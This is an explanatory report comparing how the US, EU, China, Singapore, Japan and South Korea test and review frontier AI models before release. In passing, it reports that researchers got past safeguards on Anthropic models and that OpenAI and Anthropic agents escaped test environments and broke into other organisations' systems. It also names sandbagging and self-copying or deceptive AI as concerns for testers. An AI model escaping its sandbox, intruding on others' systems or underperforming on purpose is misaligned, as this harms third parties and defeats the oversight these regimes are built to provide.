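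It can be hard for outsiders to distinguish outside verification from a company's own testing. METR drafted its summary for the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Readers can't tell which sentences Anthropic changed, if any. METR was more transparent with its reviews in March and May. It published the original and updated versions of each, with an appendix on the differences.

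Governments and companies could keep the benefits of joint work by using two teams. One would help the developer find and fix weaknesses. The other would take no part in the repairs and would test the finished product against a requirement written beforehand. The second team should still have deep access. Two teams would cost more, and a small institute may not have enough biologists or weapons specialists to staff both.

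## Can the US government stop a release after testing?

The US government can stop a release in practice, at least for a few weeks, although Congress has never passed a law for that purpose. At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that made government testing voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But later that month, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology, to make Anthropic withdraw two models it had already released. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of its next model at the government's request.

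### What the executive order sets up

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with frontier models before release. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days from 2 June to arrange these steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at hacking.
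2. They set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that definition. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials such as the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it.
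5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may have to wait longer. The order also sets no minimum, so a developer could give the government two days and still comply.

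Clause 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

NIST has only a small role. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, but NIST doesn't run the benchmark or decide which models are covered. CAISI's voluntary test agreements are separate. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, calls the choice of an intelligence agency to lead the evaluation of commercial AI significant. Because the criteria are classified, developers may not know in advance whether a model meets them, and the public can't comment on them as it can on NIST's drafts.

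The order also leaves out what happens if a model does badly. The threshold only determines which models the government wants to see early, and no step ends with a decision on whether the company may release the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other possible gaps: major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The benchmark measures only hacking, so the order wouldn't cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone building a biological weapon.

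### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model. Fortune (2026) reported that this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had no way to block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

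The letter didn't forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, so the company could have kept the models running for US citizens if it had already checked every user's citizenship. Export controls are therefore an awkward way to stop a dangerous release in the US, and they worked here only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were US citizens.

Press reports traced the government's concern to another American company, which had told senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's models and use the models' full hacking abilities. The concern didn't come from the new benchmark, which the agencies were still developing. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The government published neither the letter nor its reasons, so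 outsiders couldn't judge who was right.

The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

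Mayer Brown considers this use of the law novel in at least two ways. The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also long held that letting foreigners use software over the internet isn't an export, and its opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 taking that position are still on its website. Congress has been considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

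An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. But on 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department ended the controls altogether, as Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records. Anthropic restored the models the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Other developers therefore couldn't learn from the case how to avoid the same controls.

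### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to all its customers on 26 June. It showed the model to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, first released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that began "Bad news" and also quotes the company's announcement.

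OpenAI called the limited launch a short-term step. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence firm, reports that the company didn't think this kind of government process "should become the long-term default".

This launch followed much the same sequence as the one in the executive order, with a government preview, early access for trusted partners and then a wider release. But the agencies hadn't finished the framework, and no public document required OpenAI to wait.

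### A framework the public can't read

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that, according to the administration, the agencies met the deadline and the tests are voluntary. The White House planned to discuss the framework with industry partners on 4 August.

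The US government hasn't published the text of its AI review framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking for the text. The big companies had seen a preview that developers of open-source models largely missed. If the framework affects when a company can launch, firms that have read it can plan around it, which gives them an advantage over smaller competitors that haven't.

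Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that officials had blacked out nearly everything, leaving little beyond the names of two White House technology officials who took part in the discussions. The two sides then reached an agreement on producing documents, but in early November the administration declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

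The government has good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, but it could publish who makes each decision, how long a review can last and how a company can contest the result. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether later models, such as GPT-6 Astra in September or Fable 5.2 in November, went through the process or needed anyone's approval.

The administration has been more open about a separate agreement. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that it announced an accord with AI companies on 29 September, and that the vice president praised its preference for working with companies over regulating them. On 3 December the chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire external safety auditors by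 31 December, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. A company can therefore miss the deadline it agreed to without breaking the law.

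### Is this licensing?

Critics from different political camps think it can. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch, argues that the order had created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, similarly argues that the steps together amount to licensing, even though no single step does.

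The administration can point to the text of its order and to a legal argument. An article in Just Security says that the order couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system, because that would need a statute, and that the courts would quickly stop any attempt to run one without a plausible legal basis.

The order and the two June cases resemble an ordinary licence to different degrees:

| | Executive Order 14409 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
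|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company need permission? | No | Yes, to give any foreign person access | Not formally, but it waited for a go-ahead |
| When did the government step in? | Before release, if the developer agrees | After release | Before the broad launch |
| What was the legal basis? | None for compelling a company | Export control law | None made public |
| Was there a published standard? | No, the benchmark is classified | No | No |

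Anthropic's case is the clearest because the company needed a licence. The requirement differed from medicine licensing because it came after the release and without any published test that the models had failed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system", although its author agreed with Anthropic that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

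The case of GPT-5.6 is harder to judge. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had just happened to Anthropic. That is very plausible, since OpenAI had watched a rival lose its best products for two weeks and was unlikely to treat a request from the same government as optional. But the evidence is circumstantial, and OpenAI may also have wanted a good relationship with officials who were still designing the framework. Ropes & Gray had warned in June that voluntary schemes tend to become expected standards once most of an industry joins.

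The public record doesn't establish the think tank's further claim that the administration was punishing companies that didn't comply with its requests. The reported reason for the June letter was a way around the models' safeguards, and nothing suggests that Anthropic had refused to take part in testing. However, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes speculation that the government was singling the company out. Because the government kept its reasons secret, outsiders can't rule out either explanation.

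In June, the government decided when two leading companies could offer their best models, so critics are right that "voluntary" is a poor description. It is less clear that a licensing system now exists, because two cases in one month don't show that every release since then has needed approval. Under ordinary licensing, a company would at least know the standard, the deadline and how to appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily, but it wants Congress to grant that power explicitly, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

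### Separating the examiner from the judge

Under the executive order, the NSA helps set the threshold and its director decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch mistakes. If a faulty scoring program in the benchmark failed every model whose answers were in an unusual format, the people who wrote the program would also decide whether its results made sense.

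As a remedy, the federation proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already approves cloud services for its own use in a similar way, with outside assessors examining a service before an agency authorises it.

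This would make the assessors independent of the companies but less independent of the government, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department. The federation also acknowledges that another layer of assessment takes time and money. Time could be the bigger problem if the whole review has to fit into 30 days.

The proposal would also have NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. At present, a regional hospital group that wants early access to a model to check its own network for security holes can't find out whether it qualifies.

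### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress have proposed. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
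|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What standard applies | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Safety standards set by the government |
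| Who may block a release | The Commerce Department | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. It would also give companies a legal process to rely on, which they lacked in June.

#### How an emergency order would work

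The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how Congress might limit the power to block a model, though Trahan has since revised the bill and the details may have changed. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every very large developer would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. A developer would count as very large if its revenue was above $5 billion and it had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

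Suppose the developer of Wren, the invented coding assistant, is that big, and its verifier finds that Wren can shut down hospital networks without human help and concludes that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.

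The verifier would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could then issue a provisional order suspending Wren for up to 45 days. To keep Wren off the market after that, the Secretary would have to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

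This would have been the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It would therefore have ruled out another secret letter on those grounds, but perhaps not one based on a different concern, such as foreign espionage.

The weakest part of the July text is its standard for ordinary assessments. Verifiers would have judged whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Two competent verifiers could agree on all of Wren's test results but reach different judgments because one expected the model to prevent more cyberattacks than the other did. The developer would also have chosen and paid its verifier, as companies do with their testers now. To limit the resulting conflict of interest, the bill included government licensing and annual reports to Congress on the verifiers' independence.

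#### Government evaluators and a long wait

The SAFE AI Act avoids that conflict because the evaluators would work for the government. They would test models before a company used them internally and before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

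That would be a big change for CAISI, which has no legal authority to regulate. The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI's technical work but leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. This would reduce the problem the Federation of American Scientists sees with the NSA, because the people who developed the tests wouldn't also decide what to do about the results.

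The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to come into force. By comparison, Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven months.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with formal support from both parties, but it is still a discussion draft and Maloy is its only Republican supporter. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to start again.

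### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside their offices. The government could block risky training as well as releases. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

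The power over training would let the government act before a company starts using a new model internally. A check before release usually happens after internal use has begun.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means an industry shaping regulation for its own benefit, for instance by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic could pay for evaluators and lawyers much more easily than a start-up could. But lawmakers can write rules that apply only to the biggest companies, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act did with its strictest duties. A limit on training powerful models would also restrict Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

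Some critics of Anthropic have the opposite complaint. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Lawmakers therefore have good reason to judge Anthropic by the text of the bills it supports as well as by Amodei's essays.

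Sacks's objection also applies to the administration's own framework, which large AI companies have seen but most of their smaller competitors haven't. A secret rule is at least as open to regulatory capture as a published one.

### What California and New York require

Some state laws on frontier AI are already in force while Congress debates. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

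California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither law requires a company to get a state agency's approval before release.

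A developer in California could therefore publish a worrying test result and release the model anyway. But SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks. If a company's framework says it will hold back any model that breaks into a practice network in half its attempts, the company could be fined for releasing one that does. The company can avoid this by writing a vaguer framework, so the law's effect depends partly on how much detail the state demands. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

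## What do the European Union, China and other countries ask for before release?

The European Union, like California, lets a company release a model without an official's approval. But EU officials receive an unredacted report on the model, and since August 2026 they can order the model off the market. In China, a company must complete a filing with the internet regulator before it offers a chatbot to the public. Singapore and Japan rely on voluntary guides, and South Korea has a law with small fines.

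### The AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its strictest rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are models as capable as the most advanced ones, whose failure or misuse could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission, only a few companies make such models.

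Article 55 of the Act gives these companies four duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

The Act leaves the details to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code's chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

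Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in another way. Even for companies that sign, following the code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

#### When tests are due

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people. It must also look for other risks, such as those to privacy or public mental health.

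Suppose the developer of Wren, the invented coding assistant, signs the code and Wren is powerful enough to fall under it. Its timetable would look roughly like this:

| Time | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| During training | Runs quick tests at points it has chosen beforehand, for example each time it doubles the computing power used |
| At least 4 weeks before release | Gives testers access, if it follows the code's example of 20 business days |
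| At least 2 weeks before release | Approves its safety framework, and sends it to the EU's AI Office within 5 business days |
| Before release | Completes a full risk assessment and decides whether to go ahead |
| By release day | Sends the AI Office its report on the model |
| Every 6 months afterwards | Updates the report, if Wren is still among its most capable models and has changed |

The quick tests during training don't have to meet the code's quality standards. The code requires a full assessment only before Wren goes on the market, so the developer's own staff could use Wren for months beforehand with lighter checks. Signatories promise to stop developing or using a model if they find its risks unacceptable, but quick tests might not reveal those risks.

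#### What makes a test good enough

The tests in the full assessment need internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the conditions of the test. In the earlier example, Wren's developer used a test that lacked internal validity because it counted 40 interrupted hacking attempts as failures. External validity means that the result also applies outside the test. To support it, the developer can use varied practice networks and record how they differ from real ones. Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

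The developer must also try to draw out the model's abilities as skilfully as the criminals it is worried about would. This is stricter than NIST's draft on misuse, which lets a company make a weaker effort and account for the difference when it interprets the score. Testers must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

#### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Before release, signatories compare the results with risk tiers they have defined themselves. For the four main risks, the tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do. One tier could be, for example, "breaks into the practice network in half of its attempts". At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Signatories must also leave a safety margin in case the tests are weak, the model is later improved or safeguards stop working.

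If the risk isn't acceptable, the company has to withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. NIST's drafts contain similar advice, and in both cases the company sets its own limit. But under the European code, the company has to justify that limit to officials who can later take action against it. This makes a very high limit harder to defend, although the code sets no maximum.

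### When outside evaluators are required

Signatories have to test the model themselves and also bring in independent external evaluators. These evaluators need expertise in the particular risk, experience in testing models and good information security. Each signatory chooses its evaluators but has to explain its choice to the AI Office.

Samwald and colleagues define "independent" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. A small firm that earned most of its income from Wren's developer would probably fail this test. Accenture might pass even though Anthropic pays it directly, because it has many other clients.

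There are two exceptions. A company can do without outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Say the developer makes Wren Lite, a smaller and cheaper version. It has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer can't foresee any materially different way for Wren Lite to cause the harm in question.
2. Wren Lite scores no higher than Wren on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
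3. Nothing else known about Wren Lite, such as weaker safeguards, would make it materially riskier.

This saves scarce testers from repeating work on weaker models. But a company can also compare its new model with one that was on the market before July 2025, even if the older model never went through the code's full assessment. The company must know the older model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

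The second exception applies when a company can't find a qualified evaluator. The company must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and then treat the lack of an outside test as an extra source of uncertainty. Because few experienced testers are available, companies may need this exception often. A company could also make an unattractive offer and report that nobody suitable had accepted, so the AI Office would need to ask what the offer was.

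Outside testing continues after release. Signatories promise to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. The company normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

### What the AI Office receives

The company sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company explains in the report why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It also describes its tests, how it elicited the model's abilities and what access it gave evaluators, and attaches any available outside reports.

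For each relevant test, the company includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples from Wren's 100 hacking attempts would have had about a 93% chance of including at least one of the 40 that a server fault cut short. An official who read them carefully might have noticed the mistake. The AI Office can ask for more samples, which would help reveal rarer faults.

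The company can't redact the report unless a national security law requires it. It only has to publish a summary, and only where doing so is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

The report is due by the day of release, so the AI Office may have no time to read it before customers start using the model. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it promptly provides an interim version with its reasons for going ahead. The report therefore gives officials a record to use after release rather than a request to approve.

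Signatories also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring could report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

### The Commission's powers and its first inquiry

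The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

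The first inquiry concerns incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had questioned both companies. The Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

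The Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal proceedings could begin this month, although *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the decision may slip into January. Opening a case wouldn't mean that the Commission had found a breach.

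It isn't clear that the AI Act applies to this kind of testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers such testing, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Signatories of the code accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. The exemption could therefore be a serious obstacle to applying the Act if the model was unreleased. It would be a weaker defence for tests of a model that customers were already using.

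The timing could matter too, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them.

#### The missing European standard

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, a presumption the code doesn't provide. Europe doesn't yet have such a standard for general-purpose models. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC, the two main standards bodies involved, concerned "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

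Until a standard exists, companies can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act. They may also be able to use international standards that cover the same topics, so SC 42's work on AI testing has some practical importance in Europe.

### China's filing system

China's 2023 interim measures cover services that use generative AI to produce content for the public. A provider needs a security assessment and a filing if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a broad criterion that covers most public chatbots.

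In China, a company tests its service, writes an assessment report and applies through its local cyberspace office. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, completes the filing and publishes the service's name. The process is simpler for a business that only builds on a model with a completed filing. A travel agency that adds such a model to its booking app, for example, registers the app with the local office.

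By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, 133 services completed filings, compared with 48 in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*. Apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

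Some businesses don't realise they may have to meet requirements before launch. Two Chinese lawyers, 朱 and 吕 (2026), write in *企业AI备案了吗* ("Has your company's AI been filed?") that companies adding a model to customer service or marketing often give too little thought to whether they can launch straight away.

Filing is formally different from licensing, but the requirement to file has much the same effect on a company planning a public launch. The CAC may take down services that haven't filed, especially if they have many users or produce illegal content, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide.

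### What China's standard counts as unsafe

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect in November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its stated purpose includes supporting filing and registration. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that helped draft it.

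The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, and companies need a minimum number of test questions for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, separatism, harming the national image, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
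| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, danger to physical or mental health | 20 |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

These minimums add up to 17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 questions. The full bank must contain at least 2,000, so the company decides how to distribute the other 870.

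Some of these risks would appear on almost any country's list, but others are included to protect the government from criticism. An accurate account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square could count as unsafe if the grader thought it harmed the national image. A high pass rate therefore partly measures how well the company has censored its model.

None of the 31 categories deals specifically with cyberattacks or with help in making biological weapons. The standard also has no equivalent of the European rule that testers should find out the most a model can do. A model that is excellent at hacking could pass if its answers to the test questions were acceptable.

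#### One test from start to finish

A Chinese company that wants to launch a chatbot first checks its training data. Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which 96% must be free of illegal or "unhealthy" content. Software then checks at least a tenth of all the data, and 98% of that sample must pass.

The company also writes three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. The main bank has 2,000 questions about the 31 risks. Another has 500 questions that Heron should refuse, such as a request for a speech promoting terrorism. The last has 500 that it should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes. The company draws random samples from these banks and gets the following results:

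| Check | Smallest sample | Requirement | First test | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, judged by people | 1,000 | At least 90% | 93% | 92% |
| Acceptable answers, judged by software | 1,000 | At least 90% | 91% | 91% |
| Refuses questions it should refuse | 300 | At least 95% | 288 (96%) | 283 (94.3%) |
| Refuses questions it should answer | 300 | At most 5% | 18 (6%) | 11 (3.7%) |

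Heron fails the first test because it refuses 18 harmless questions and the limit is 15. The company trains it to be more forthcoming. Heron then answers more of the harmless questions, but it also answers two more harmful questions than the limit allows, so it fails again and needs more work.

The two refusal rates stop a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. They also require Heron to answer ordinary questions about China's political system, and the graders have to find its answers acceptable.

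#### How much a pass proves

With a sample of 1,000, the margin of error on Heron's 93% is only about 1.6 percentage points, so chance matters less than the company's control over the questions. The company writes them and can choose easy ones. It may also use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. The international network of measurement institutes recommends keeping those questions separate from the ones in the final test, but the standard doesn't require this.

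A pass rate of 90% also allows up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for clumsy remarks about someone's age but is far too lenient for instructions that could kill people. The standard applies one overall rate to all 31 risks, so Heron could pass even if all its failures concerned a single risk.

The requirements have an advantage over most American and European guidance because they include numbers. An official with Heron's question bank could draw a new sample, repeat the test and get a clear pass or fail.

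### Who does the testing in China

Much of the standard comes from a 2024 technical document by National Technical Committee 260, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It already contained the 31 risks, the question bank sizes and the main pass rates.

Under the 2024 document, the company could do the assessment itself or hire a third party. If it did its own, the report had to be signed by the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the whole assessment and the person in charge of its legal part. One person could fill two of these roles. Signing gives them a personal reason to make sure the report is accurate, though they still work for the company that wants to launch.

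A company could also submit a report that only partly met the requirements if it explained the gaps, for example by describing an equally effective method it had used instead or a plan to fix the problem. The regulator therefore had some discretion to accept a filing that failed an item.

The 2025 standard adds detailed methods for checking each requirement, including what to inspect and what counts as a pass. The methods are for reference, and outside assessors and government departments can also use them. CSET's translators say it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, since Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

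The 2024 document also told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The 2025 standard doesn't mention these dangers. The earlier warning had no test attached, so dropping it didn't remove a requirement.

### What changed in China in 2026

An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It commits the government to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The commitment is general, but more specific rules could build on it.

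China's new rules on human-like AI are more concrete. In April, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other authorities adopted interim measures for services that imitate a human companion (Digital Policy Alert, *Cyberspace Administration of China and four co-issuing authorities adopted Interim Measures*). Services that reach certain thresholds, such as a million registered users, now need a security assessment. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports that provincial regulators will review providers' assessment reports and audits every year.

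App stores also have to check that a service has done its assessment and filing. This could be quite effective because a few large stores are easier to supervise than hundreds of small developers, and a service that can't get into the stores loses most of its potential users.

New rules or guidance on AI ethics and agents also came out in July. Zhao, a lawyer who follows Chinese AI policy, sees a move from broad principles towards detailed rules based on risk. The assessment of companion services fits this trend, because the duty depends on how many people could be affected. GB/T 45654 still uses the same pass rates regardless of how many users a chatbot has.

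### Singapore, Japan and South Korea

Singapore concentrates on applications, the products that businesses build on top of a model. In 2025 its government published a draft starter kit for testing them. It covers four common problems: made-up answers, undesirable content, leaks of confidential data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. A bank could use it to check whether its chatbot invents interest rates or reveals another customer's balance. In NIST's terms, the bank would be validating the chatbot for its own use. The kit is voluntary, and the bank doesn't have to send anyone the results.

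Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to red-teaming in September 2024. It covers planning the exercise, working out how someone might attack the system, carrying out the attacks and reporting what needs fixing. The institute recommends red-teaming both before and after release, because the system and the attacks change. The guide is voluntary, and Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties for companies that ignore such advice.

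South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European threshold, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

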